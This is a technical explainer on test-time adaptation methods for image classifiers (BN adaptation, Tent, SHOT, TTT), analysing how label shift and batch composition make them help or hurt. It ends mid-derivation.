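# When test-time adaptation helps under distribution shift and when it hurts: the role of label shift and classifier quality

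## Test-time adaptation, kinds of shift and kinds of test stream

Test-time adaptation (TTA) updates a trained model while it is in use, drawing only on the unlabelled inputs the model is given to classify. It is meant to cope with distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the data the model later receives. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) contrasts TTA with older domain adaptation, which typically needs the labelled training data and the new data together. That can be impossible when the training data are private, as medical images often are. TTA needs only the trained model and the new inputs. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes TTA as the part of test-time learning concerned mainly with robustness to shift. Much of the research concerns image classifiers,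 and a recurring finding is that the same method can lower a classifier's error on one stream of images and raise it on another.

A classifier that labels the objects in front of a vehicle might be trained on clear city photographs, with cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians in equal numbers. If the vehicle then joins a motorway in fog, the images turn grey and lose contrast, and nearly every object is a car. The look of the images and the class mix have changed at once, and an adaptation method without labels cannot directly tell the two changes apart. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) motivate *NOTE* with much the same case, in which cars dominate what a self-driving system encounters on a highway but less so downtown. They also built a test of this kind from recorded drives in the KITTI dataset. They cropped each frame to its largest object and rendered heavy rain over the frames, keeping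 them in their recorded order.

### Two textbook shifts, and a common case that fits neither

Write x for an image and y for its correct label. The source is the joint distribution pₛ(x, y) behind the training data, and the target is the distribution pₜ(x, y) behind the images that arrive in use. Any joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

In the textbook definition of covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, pₛ(x) ≠ pₜ(x), but the correct label for a given input does not, pₛ(y|x) = pₜ(y|x). In label shift, the class proportions change, pₛ(y) ≠ pₜ(y), but each class looks as it did before, pₛ(x|y) = pₜ(x|y). The definition of label shift comes from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018), which motivates it with medical diagnosis. Diseases cause symptoms, so an epidemic raises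 the number of patients with a disease but doesn't change the symptoms it causes.

"Label shift" is also used more loosely. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) defines it only as pₛ(y) ≠ pₜ(y), and most work on TTA does the same. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments as combining label shift with covariate shift on corrupted images. That description makes sense only under the looser definition, because a corruption changes how every class looks.

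The foggy motorway satisfies neither strict definition. A car in fog does not look like a car in sunshine, so p(x|y) has changed and strict label shift fails. Covariate shift fails for a less obvious reason. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x), so the right answer for an ambiguous image depends on how common the classes are. Suppose that a grey box in the fog is equally likely to come from a car or from a lorry. In a foggy city with as many lorries as cars, the probability of "car" is one half. On a foggy motorway with nineteen cars to every lorry it is 0.95, for exactly the same pixels. The covariate definition could survive a new class mix only if every image settled its own label beyond doubt, and fog works against that. (If the source never produces such an image at all, pₛ(y|x) has no value there, and the definition holds only by convention.)

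The kind of shift matters because a correction derived for one kind relies on that kind's assumptions. Lipton and colleagues estimate the new class proportions from a classifier's outputs, and their guarantee requires the inputs within each class to have the same distribution as in training.

### The corruption benchmarks

Three benchmarks supply much of the evidence, and all three change the look of the images alone. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation images of ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and damaged them by program in 15 ways:

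- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

ImageNet-C includes each corruption at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the image set. Each image gets its own fog pattern. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to the test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small images with 10 and 100 classes.

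Corrupting an image does not change its label. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define corruption robustness as the probability that the classifier f gives the original label y to the corrupted image c(x), averaged over corruptions c. Because the labels don't change, the classes also stay exactly balanced, with 1,000 images per class for each corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, 100 in CIFAR-100-C and 50 in ImageNet-C.

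The usual protocol for TTA uses the highest corruption severity, tests each corruption separately, shuffles the images and feeds them to the model in batches, commonly of 64. The source model was normally trained on balanced data too, so this is a matched stream, meaning that its class proportions and mixing resemble those of the training data. *DELTA* (Zhao, Chen and Xia, 2023) calls it the most common scenario in the field. It is still standard, although recent work such as *GoTTA be Diverse* (Alhuwaider, Alsaedy and colleagues, 2026) also tests on an ordered stream. A gain on the shuffled stream is good evidence that a method handles changes in image appearance, but it does not show how the method handles a change in class mix.

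### How researchers build other streams

Researchers usually make class proportions uneven by sampling them from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to one. A single number, alpha, sets how uneven the shares are, and smaller values make them more uneven. With ten classes, equal shares would be 10% each, but the largest share averages about 29% at alpha = 1 and about two thirds at alpha = 0.1.

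Papers write this number as α, δ, ρ or γ. They also use the shares to divide different things, a difference that matters more. In *DELTA*, Zhao and colleagues divide each class over time. They cut the stream into ten pieces, draw ten shares for each class, and distribute that class's images accordingly. If the shares for dogs were 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and seven zeros, then 700 of 1,000 dogs would land in one piece, 200 in another and 100 in a third. Every image still appears once, so the stream as a whole stays balanced and only its order changes. Gong and colleagues build their CIFAR streams in much the same way, with the number set to 0.1 by default. Alhuwaider and colleagues say they instead draw the class proportions of each batch, also at 0.1.

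Zhao and colleagues also present alpha as the severity of label shift in the *Pitfalls* benchmark. An unadapted classifier with fixed statistics labels each image independently, so reordering a fixed set of images cannot change its average error. In *DELTA*, the source model's score is indeed constant across the ordered streams. In the *Pitfalls* experiment on clean CIFAR-10, however, the source model's error varies with alpha, so the set of images must have changed, and possibly their order too. Any effect measured there reflects these changes combined.

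A second construction is the long-tailed stream, in which class counts fall exponentially from the most common class to the rarest. In *DELTA*, Zhao and colleagues set the steepness with an imbalance factor π, the size of the smallest class divided by that of the largest. With K classes and a largest count of n₁, the k-th count is n₁ · π^((k−1)/(K−1)). For ten classes, a largest count of 1,000 and π = 0.1, the counts are 1,000, 774, 599, 464, 359, 278, 215, 167, 129 and 100. The most common class then makes up about a quarter of the stream, so the imbalance is milder than in a typical Dirichlet draw with concentration 0.1 and much milder than in the motorway example. Zhao and colleagues use π = 0.1 and 0.05 in their main experiments and 0.001 as an extreme case.

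A cruder method is to sort the stream by class, which Gong and colleagues do for ImageNet-C because it has too few images per class for their Dirichlet recipe. It has 50 images per class, so a batch of 64 from the sorted stream holds two or three of the 1,000 classes. Burns and Steinhardt instead keep only the first k classes of CIFAR-10-C, while the classifier still chooses among all ten. Other streams also change the images' appearance over time, as in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023), which combines Dirichlet ordering with a changing corruption.

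Some test streams are naturally correlated and imbalanced. For *DELTA*, Zhao and colleagues assembled 49,006 segments from 1,686 YouTube videos, covering 21 object categories. An object usually stays in view for several frames, so neighbouring images share a class. Some categories are also much more common than others.

The table gives invented but realistic counts for one batch of 64 images from a ten-class collection.

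| Stream | Plane | Car | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and shuffled | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Dirichlet shares, alpha = 0.1 | 0 | 43 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| About 90% cars | 0 | 58 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Even the balanced stream does not yield exactly balanced batches. In a batch of 64 with 10 classes, each class has an expected count of 6.4 and a standard deviation of about 2.4, so counts of four and nine are common. On ImageNet-C, a batch of 64 must miss at least 936 of the 1,000 classes.

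### Three class mixes that papers often merge

"The class distribution" of an experiment can refer to the class mix of the whole stream, of each batch, or of the classifier's training data. These vary independently. Sorting CIFAR-10-C by class produces an ordered stream, in which the whole is balanced but nearly every batch contains a single class. Shuffling a long-tailed set produces a skewed stream, in which every batch is skewed in roughly the same way as the whole. For a method that computes its statistics from the current batch, the two streams may be equally abnormal at any given moment, but averaging over many batches recovers a balanced mix only in the ordered stream.

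Zhao and colleagues make this separation explicit in *DELTA*. They define four scenarios by combining independent or dependent sampling with balanced or imbalanced classes. The more recent *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also formalizes a stream along two dimensions, global distribution shift and local temporal correlation. The first dimension can include both the fog and a lasting change in the class mix, so it alone does not separate the two changes on the motorway.

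The class mix of the training data gets less attention. *DELTA* deals with it in a footnote. Its experiments mostly use models trained on balanced data, and the footnote's remedy for skewed training data is a standard adjustment during training that brings the model closer to one trained on balanced data. The *Pitfalls* benchmark is unusual in varying the training mix deliberately. Zhao and colleagues train the last layer of a classifier on Dirichlet-skewed data, then test it on streams with the same skew, a different skew, a milder skew (alpha = 1) and uniform class proportions. For this classifier, the stream with the same skew matches the training data and the uniform stream does not, because a balanced stream is matched only when the training data were also balanced.

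### The parts of the model that adaptation touches

An image classifier of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor, which is nearly the whole network, turns an image x into a vector of numbers g(x). The classifier head, which is the last linear layer, uses that vector to compute one score per class, W·g(x) + b. The model predicts the class with the highest score. The two parts can fail separately. For example, a head trained mostly on cars can lead the model to predict "car" too often even when the feature extractor produces good features for every image.

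Inside many feature extractors sit batch normalization (BN) layers. The network's intermediate output consists of channels, each a grid of responses to some learned pattern. For each channel, a BN layer subtracts a mean μ from every value v, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale γ and offset β:

BN(v) = γ · (v − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the layer computes μ and σ² over all images and grid positions in the current batch, and keeps a running average of each. After training, it normally uses these averages. Several TTA methods, including BN adaptation and Tent, use statistics from the test data instead.

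Those statistics depend on both the look of the images and the class mix. For example, a channel that responds to wheels might average 3 on cars and 1 on every other class. On balanced data with ten classes, its mean is 1.2. On the batch with 58 cars, its mean is (58 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 64, or about 2.8, even though the images have no fog. The channel mean alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a change in the look of the images from a change in the class mix.

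### Resets and scores

Methods also differ in how long they keep their updates. The *Pitfalls* benchmark calls adaptation online if it carries each update over to later batches, and episodic if it returns to the source model for every batch. Online adaptation can accumulate mistakes as well as knowledge of the fog. Liang and colleagues add a third setting, in which the method passes over the entire test set several times before predicting anything, so results from this setting do not apply directly to a live stream. Alhuwaider and colleagues use "episodic" differently, to mean a reset at the start of each corruption. A run that keeps its updates through all the fog images and resets before the snow is therefore episodic in their paper but online in the *Pitfalls* sense.

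Researchers report results as accuracy, the percentage of images the model labels correctly, or as error, which is 100 minus accuracy. A fall in error from 40% to 30% is a gain of 10 percentage points and a relative reduction of 25%. Hendrycks and Dietterich use mean corruption error, which divides a model's errors by those of an older network, AlexNet, so its values are not comparable with plain error rates.

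On skewed streams, how accuracy is averaged also matters. *DELTA* reports accuracy averaged over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A model that answers "car" for every image in the last row of the table labels 58 of 64 images correctly, an accuracy of 91%, but its accuracy averaged over the four classes present is 25%.

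## How BN adaptation, Tent, SHOT and TTT change a model

BN adaptation, Tent, SHOT and test-time training (TTT) differ in how much of the network they change. BN adaptation replaces the stored means and variances in the BN layers with statistics from the test images and leaves the trained weights unchanged. Tent also trains the scales and offsets of those layers. SHOT trains the whole feature extractor and keeps the classifier head fixed. TTT trains the lower layers on a second task, such as predicting the angle of a rotated image. All four adapt without correct labels, so each relies on some other quantity computed from the test images. In most cases, that quantity depends on the class mix as well as on how the images look.

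### BN adaptation

The simplest form of BN adaptation is prediction-time batch normalization (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*). A batch of test images passes through the network once. The first BN layer computes the mean and variance of each channel over that batch and uses them in place of the stored training averages. Each later BN layer, up to the classifier head, does the same with values that the earlier ones have already corrected. The trained scale γ and offset β do not change, and nothing carries over to the next batch. AdaBN, an older form of the same idea, computes the statistics over all the test data.

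*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) explains why this might work. If fog adds 2 to every value in a channel, the channel's mean also rises by 2, so subtracting the new mean cancels the shift exactly and later layers receive values in their usual range. Dividing by the new standard deviation cancels a stretch or a squeeze in the same way. Neither step can repair a corruption that scrambles the values or wipes out the pattern the channel detects.

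A small batch gives noisy statistics. Schneider and colleagues therefore mix the two sets:

μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μ̂ₜ

σ̄² = N/(N + n) · σₛ² + n/(N + n) · σ̂ₜ²

Here μₛ and σₛ² are the stored training statistics, μ̂ₜ and σ̂ₜ² are computed from the n test images, and N is a pseudo-sample count that gives the training statistics as much weight as N additional images. Setting N = 0 discards the training statistics, and increasing N without limit recovers the source model. Schneider and colleagues suggest an N between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images. In their ImageNet-C experiments, adaptation with N = 0 needed about eight images to outperform the unadapted model, whereas with N = 16 even a single image helped.

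Their error bound also shows what N trades off. If the test images are independent draws with true channel mean μₜ and variance σₜ², the expected squared error of the mixed mean is

(N/(N + n))² · (μₛ − μₜ)² + n/(N + n)² · σₜ²

The first term is the price of holding on to an outdated mean, and the second is sampling noise. Their sum is smallest at N = σₜ²/(μₛ − μₜ)², whatever the batch size. A channel whose mean has moved by a quarter of a standard deviation calls for N = 16, and one that has moved by a tenth calls for N = 100. (The bound also covers the variance, which complicates the choice, and it ignores the structure of the network.)

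The calculation treats a change in μₜ, the mean of the test stream, the same way whether fog or a surplus of cars caused it. Suppose the wheel channel has a value of 3 on every car and 1 on everything else. On balanced data its mean is 1.2 and its standard deviation is 0.6, so a car normalizes to +3.0 and anything else to −0.3. On the batch with 58 cars, the mean rises to about 2.8 and the standard deviation is 0.58, so a car normalizes to +0.3 and anything else to −3.1. The later layers learned to treat +3.0 as a sign of wheels, but cars no longer produce that value. Mixing reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, since the mean is still 2.5 with N = 16 and 1.7 with N = 128. Burns and Steinhardt analyse the same effect with two Gaussian classes.

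Nado and colleagues assume independent draws from a single test distribution, which an ordered stream violates. In one experiment, they stored the statistics of the first batch of 500 images for each corruption and reused them for all later batches, with very little loss in performance. This suggests that the particular batch matters less than the distribution it comes from. Reusing the statistics is convenient if the first batch is typical, but if that batch were mostly cars, every later batch would be normalized with skewed statistics.

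The images must also share a corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, BN adaptation lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Nado and colleagues found that even with up to 19 corruption types at once, test statistics still gave better-calibrated predictions than training statistics, meaning that the model's confidence was closer to its actual accuracy. The two findings are compatible because calibration and accuracy can change independently.

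### Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *TENT*, start from BN adaptation and add a training step. Its objective is the entropy of the model's predictions. If the model gives class c the probability p_c, then

H = −Σ_c p_c · log p_c

With natural logarithms and ten classes, H runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to about 2.3, when all ten have equal shares. In the default online version, each batch goes through these steps:

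1. Run the batch through the network, with the batch's own means and variances in every BN layer.
2. Output the predictions.
3. Average the entropy of those predictions, and compute its gradient with respect to the scales γ and offsets β of all BN layers.
4. Move γ and β one step in the direction that lowers the entropy, and keep the new values.

The update changes only the scales and offsets, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. Because the predictions come before the update, a batch benefits from its own update only if it goes through the network a second time. A skewed batch can therefore do harm immediately, by distorting the means and variances, and again in later batches, through the update it helps produce.

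Wang and colleagues chose entropy because it is correlated with error. On CIFAR-100-C, low-entropy predictions were more often correct, and entropy was higher under stronger corruptions. But these correlations were observed in a model that was not being trained to be confident, so lowering entropy does not necessarily lower error.

A single image shows why. With two classes, let z be the score of the first class minus the score of the second, so that the first class has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The derivative of the entropy is then

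dH/dz = −z · p · (1 − p)

Lowering the entropy raises z when z is positive and lowers it when z is negative, so the model becomes more confident in whichever class it already favors. If it mistakes a car for a lorry with 60% confidence, entropy minimization pushes it towards 100% "lorry", where the entropy is zero but the answer is still wrong. This is the trivial solution for one prediction, and nothing in the image alone prevents it.

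Tent guards against this by optimizing shared parameters over a whole batch. The same scales and offsets apply to all 64 images, so the other images determine which way an image near the boundary moves. The derivative above is zero at a confidence of exactly 50%, largest in magnitude at about 82%, and close to zero near 100%, so moderately confident images have the most influence on the update. If most of them are classified correctly and they come from many classes, the doubtful images have a good chance of moving the right way. In a batch with 58 cars, nearly all the influence comes from cars.

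Sharing parameters does not fully rule out the trivial solution, since a model that confidently gives every image the same label also has zero entropy. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, describe entropy minimization as a limiting case of pseudo-labelling. In pseudo-labelling, a "teacher" copy of the model predicts labels and a "student" copy trains on them. Entropy minimization updates the teacher instantly, so the model trains on its own current output, with no earlier copy to stabilize it.

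Recomputing and accumulating lead to different results over long runs. In *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2023), the running error of BN adaptation levelled off after about 2,000 images of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. On blurred ImageNet-C images, Tent's results began to worsen after 10,000 to 20,000 images, which the paper attributes to confirmation bias. The model's accuracy before adaptation also matters. Wang and colleagues report that a model trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and that Tent raised the error rate to 79.8%.

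### SHOT

SHOT stands for Source HypOthesis Transfer, where "hypothesis" means the classifier head. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, freeze the head because it retains information about where the features of each class lay in the training data. They then train the feature extractor until the features of the new images fall where the old head can classify them. The loss has three parts:

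L = L_ent + L_div + λ · L_pseudo

L_ent is the average entropy of the predictions, as in Tent. L_div, the diversity term, works on p̄, the average of all the predicted probability vectors. With K classes,

L_div = Σ_k p̄_k · log p̄_k = KL(p̄ ‖ uniform) − log K

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are equal. L_div is therefore smallest when the model predicts every class equally often. Minimizing the two terms together pushes the model toward predictions that are "individually certain and globally diverse" and rules out giving every image the same label.

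L_pseudo trains the model on labels that come from the layout of the features. Liang and colleagues were concerned about images such as one from the second of five classes with predicted probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which entropy minimization would push towards the first class. They therefore compute the labels in four steps:

1. For each class, average the features of all test images, weighting each image by its predicted probability of belonging to that class. The result is the class centroid.
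2. Give each image the label of its nearest centroid, by cosine distance.
3. Recompute each centroid as the plain average of the images that now carry its label.
4. Assign the labels again.

The head put the example image in the first class, but the image can still get the right label if its features lie among those of the second class. L_pseudo is the usual classification loss with these labels as targets, and its weight λ is 0.3 in most of the experiments.

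Class imbalance can distort the first centroids. For example, a set of 1,000 images might contain 700 cars and 33 frogs. If each frog has a frog probability of 0.8 and each car has one of 0.05, the frogs contribute a total weight of about 26 to the frog centroid and the cars contribute 35, so the cars influence it more than the frogs do. The second round may correct this if enough frogs are labeled correctly in the first.

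SHOT's published procedure runs offline. At the start of each pass through the test set, it recomputes the pseudo-labels for all the images, then trains on batches of 64, for up to 15 passes. On a live stream, p̄ and the centroids have to come from the current batch or from a store of recent features.

### SHOT's diversity term on a skewed stream

Consider a ten-class stream in which 70% of the images belong to one class and the other nine classes share the rest equally, at 3.33% each. A perfect, fully confident model has p̄ = (0.7, 0.033, …, 0.033), and its diversity term is

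L_div = 0.7 · ln 0.7 + 0.3 · ln 0.0333 ≈ −0.25 − 1.02 = −1.27

The minimum is −ln 10 ≈ −2.30. The perfect model scores 1.03 above this because its predictions match the true class mix. To reach the minimum with confident predictions, a model would have to cut the common class from 70% of its predictions to 10%, mislabeling at least 60 of every 100 images.

| Confident predictions on the 70% stream | Accuracy | L_ent | L_div | Sum |
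|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every image correct | 100% | 0 | −1.27 | −1.27 |
| Equal use of all ten classes, with as few errors as possible | 40% | 0 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Every image in the common class | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy alone cannot distinguish the three rows. Adding the diversity term correctly ranks the collapsed model last, but it ranks the model with 40% accuracy first.

Training moves one prediction at a time, so the pull on a single image matters too. Take an image whose probability is split between the common class and one rare class. Moving a little probability from the common class to the rare one changes the sum of the two terms in proportion to

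ln(p_common / p_rare) − ln(0.7 / 0.0333) = ln(p_common / p_rare) − ln 21

This is negative, so the loss falls, whenever the odds in favour of the common class are below 21 to 1. An image that the model places in the common class with 90% confidence therefore moves towards the rare class, and only images above 95.5% do not. On a balanced stream the threshold would be 50%. Bayes' rule implies the opposite correction. If a model trained on balanced data gives each class 50%, the probability of the common class should rise to 95.5% on the skewed stream.

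A correct pseudo-label offers little protection at first. With λ = 0.3 it lowers the threshold only to about 94%. (These thresholds hold at the start of adaptation, since p̄ itself changes as predictions move, and the shared feature extractor doesn't let each image move freely.)

Small batches create a similar penalty without any skew. If p̄ is computed from a single ImageNet-C batch of 64 images, which contains at most 64 of the 1,000 classes, the penalty for perfect predictions on a balanced stream is at least ln(1000/64) ≈ 2.75, more than the penalty on the 70% stream.

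Liang and colleagues recognized part of the problem. Their appendix notes that the diversity term encourages a uniform label distribution, and they drop the term when the test data contain only some of the training classes. *Source Data-absent Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Hypothesis Transfer and Labeling Transfer* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version, puts a weight on the term and sets that weight to zero in this case. This requires someone to know that classes are missing, and it doesn't address a stream like the one above, where all ten classes occur.

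Dropping the diversity term can also reduce accuracy. On Office-Home, a dataset of images of 65 kinds of everyday objects in four visual styles, the source model averaged 60.2% accuracy. Entropy minimization alone lowered that to 55.5%, and adding the diversity term raised it to 70.5%. The term evidently helps when the classes are not too uneven, and a weaker version of it might be the better choice on a mildly skewed stream.

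### TTT

BN adaptation and Tent can start from any suitable trained network, but TTT has to begin during training because the model needs a second output. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) build a Y-shaped network whose lower layers form an encoder shared by two branches. One branch predicts the class, and the other predicts the image's rotation (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). The rotation task is self-supervised because the program that rotates the image also records the angle as the label. During training, Sun and colleagues add the two losses and train the encoder and both branches together on the labelled source data.

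In use, the standard version treats each image separately:

1. Make randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image, and rotate them by known angles.
2. Take ten gradient steps on the rotation loss, changing the encoder.
3. Predict the class of the original image with the updated encoder and the unchanged class branch.
4. Restore the encoder.

The online version takes one step per image and keeps the updated encoder for the next. Both versions update the encoder on an image before predicting its label, whereas Tent by default predicts first and then updates.

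Sun and colleagues also replace batch normalization with group normalization, which computes its statistics within each image, because a batch of copies of one image gives unreliable BN statistics. With this change, the standard version's prediction for an image doesn't depend on any other test image, so reordering or skewing the stream cannot change it. The online version lacks this protection because its encoder keeps the updates from earlier images. Sun and colleagues shuffled the test set before every online run, so their experiments don't show how much the order matters.

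#### When the two gradients agree

Better rotation guesses do not automatically mean better class predictions. Let lₘ be the loss on the main task (the class), lₛ the loss on the self-supervised task (the angle), and θ the parameters. Sun and colleagues prove that an update helps if

⟨∇lₘ(x, y; θ), ∇lₛ(x; θ)⟩ > ε

for some positive ε. The left side is the inner product of the two gradients. It is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, so that a step that lowers one loss also tends to lower the other.

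A step of size η along −∇lₛ changes the main loss lₘ by −η times the inner product of the two losses' gradients, plus an error from curvature. If M bounds the curvature of lₘ and G bounds the length of the gradients, that error is at most M·η²·G²/2. When the inner product is at least ε, a step of size η = ε/(M·G²) therefore lowers lₘ by at least ε²/(2·M·G²). The theorem assumes that lₘ is convex, which is not true for deep networks.

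Sun and colleagues tested the idea on a deep network anyway. For each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, they compared the average inner product with the improvement from TTT. The correlation was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online one, which strongly supports the mechanism on balanced data. However, the inner product can't guide the use of TTT on unlabelled images, because computing ∇lₘ requires the correct label y. The theorem also guarantees only a lower loss on an image, which may not be enough to correct a wrong prediction.

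The condition does not depend on class proportions, but some classes can satisfy it better than others. Sun and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 model on video frames from seven classes. TTT raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6%, but accuracy on aeroplanes stayed at 70.2%. Many of the aeroplane images had black margins on two sides, which reveal the rotation angle, and others showed the plane surrounded by sky, with nothing to indicate which way was up. TTT would have little to learn from a stream made up mostly of aeroplanes.

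Training a model on two tasks together does not guarantee that updating it on one will improve the other, either. *MT3* (2021) replaced rotation with a task in the style of BYOL, a method that trains a network to represent two altered views of an image alike. Before any updates, the jointly trained model was more accurate than the rotation model, but updating it at test time lowered its average accuracy by 0.5 points, whereas the rotation updates of Sun and colleagues had added 2.3. *MT3* therefore includes the update in training, so that a single step at test time improves accuracy. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) uses another task, reconstructing hidden parts of the image.

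#### What TTT++ added

In 2021, Liu, Kothari and colleagues, in *TTT++*, showed how TTT can fail under a large shift. The encoder can become very good at the auxiliary task while it mixes up the classes, because the auxiliary loss places no limit on where the features go. They also derived the accuracy in the extreme case where the features retain nothing about the class beyond what the auxiliary label gives away:

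accuracy = Σ_s P(s) · Σ_m P(m|s)²

Here s runs over the auxiliary labels and m over the classes. A rotation angle carries no information about the class, so with ten equally common classes every P(m|s) is 0.1 and the accuracy is 10%, no better than chance. Real encoders are far from this extreme, but the formula explains why Liu and colleagues wanted an auxiliary task closer to classification. They replaced rotation with contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to produce similar features for two altered copies of one image and dissimilar features for different images.

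Their other addition limits how far the features move. After training, they store the mean and covariance of the training features. At test time, they penalize the squared distance between these statistics and those of the test features, at the outputs of both the encoder and the auxiliary branch. Reliable estimates require several images per class, or more than about 1,000 images for CIFAR-100, so they keep a queue of features from recent batches.

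The penalty makes TTT depend on the class mix, which the standard version avoids. On a stream that is 70% cars, even good features have a different mean from the training features, because cars make up a larger share of the stream than of the training data. The penalty then shifts features that were already correct, much as SHOT's diversity term changes correct predictions. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume in their theoretical analysis that training and test labels have the same distribution. A longer queue makes the estimates more stable and can help on an ordered stream, but it doesn't help when the class skew is lasting.

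The table lists what each method needs to work as intended. Some of these conditions appear in the papers, and others follow from the methods' objectives.

| Method | Class mix | Batch or stream | Source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN adaptation | Close to the training mix, so that changes in channel means reflect the look of the images | One shared corruption, and enough images for stable statistics; pseudo-samples help small batches | Has BN layers, and its features survive the corruption |
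| Tent | As for BN adaptation, with no class dominating the updates | As for BN adaptation; later batches resemble earlier ones, because updates persist | Has BN layers, and its more confident predictions are mostly right |
| SHOT | Roughly uniform while the diversity term is active | The whole test set over several passes, or batches that cover the classes well | Has a usable head, and predictions good enough to form centroids |
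| TTT, standard | No explicit condition | A single image is enough | Trained in advance on both tasks, with gradients that agree |
| TTT, online | No explicit condition, but the encoder carries over the effects of earlier images | A constant or slowly changing shift | As for standard TTT |
| TTT++ | The same as in training | A queue with several images per class | Trained on both tasks, with stored feature means and covariances |

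## Theory: when re-centring removes a shift and when it adds error

BN adaptation subtracts the mean of the test images, which depends on both the corruption and the class mix. We can separate these two effects exactly in a model with one feature and two classes. The model is also relevant to Tent, which starts from the same test statistics.

### One feature and two classes

Let the feature x have a normal distribution around μ for positive images and around −μ for negative ones, with standard deviation σ in both classes. The classes were equally common in training, so the best threshold is zero, and the source model labels an image positive when x is above zero. At test time, a corruption can add a constant δ, the translation, to every value of x, and the share of positive images can move from one half to another value π. (This π is not the imbalance factor of *DELTA*.) On the foggy motorway,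 the fog changes δ and the surplus of cars changes π.

After the translation, the midpoint between the two class means is δ. If the threshold lies a distance t to the right of that midpoint, the error rate is

R(t) = π · Φ((t − μ)/σ) + (1 − π) · Φ(−(t + μ)/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The first term counts positive images below the threshold, and the second counts negative images above it. Keeping the source model and re-centring it differ only in t:

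- Keeping the source model leaves the threshold at zero, so t = −δ.
- Re-centring moves the threshold to the mean of the test stream, which is δ + μ(2π − 1), so t = μ(2π − 1).

Re-centring removes δ entirely but makes the threshold depend on the class mix. When π = 1/2, t is zero and the model is as accurate as it was before the corruption, however large the translation; otherwise the threshold is off centre. A BN layer also divides by the standard deviation, but this changes no predictions here because rescaling the values around the threshold does not move any of them across it.

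### A skewed stream, with and without a translation

Burns and Steinhardt illustrate the problem with μ = 2, σ = 1 and a stream that is seven eighths negative, with no translation. The source model's error stays at Φ(−2), or 2.3%. The mean of the stream is now −1.5, so re-centring moves the threshold there and raises the error to 27%. The common class's error rises from 2.3% to 30.9%, while the rare class's error falls to 0.02%. The average of the two class errors is only about 15%, so class-averaged scores can understate this kind of harm.

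The table adds a translation to the example. Its figures for translated streams are not published results but a calculation from R(t).

| Translation δ | Balanced: keep | Balanced: re-centre | 7/8 negative: keep | 7/8 negative: re-centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 42.1% | 2.3% | 10.5% | 27.0% |
| −1.5 | 15.4% | 2.3% | 3.9% | 27.0% |
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 27.0% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 2.3% | 13.9% | 27.0% |
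| 1.5 | 15.4% | 2.3% | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| 3 | 42.1% | 2.3% | 73.6% | 27.0% |

On the skewed stream, re-centring helps only when δ is above 1.5. A translation to the right pushes the common negative images over the source model's threshold, and beyond 1.5 this causes more errors than re-centring's misplaced threshold does. For negative δ, re-centring never helps. However far the images move to the left, the source model can at worst label them all negative, which is wrong for only 12.5% of them.

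When the skew is milder, re-centring raises the error over a much narrower range of translations. If 40% of the images are positive, that range is only about −0.62 to 0.4. BN adaptation can therefore be worth using under severe corruption even when the stream is moderately skewed.

An ordered stream can be worse than either. When a batch contains only one class, the batch mean is that class's mean, so after re-centring half of the images fall on the wrong side of the threshold, whatever the values of μ, σ and δ.

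### Why the threshold moves the wrong way

*When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) proves that the example generalises. Under pure label shift, with δ = 0 and any π other than one half, re-centring on the true mean of the stream always has a higher error than keeping the source model.

The proof compares the new mean with the best threshold. At the best threshold, a small step to the right would lose exactly as many positive images as it would gain negative ones. Setting the two densities equal gives

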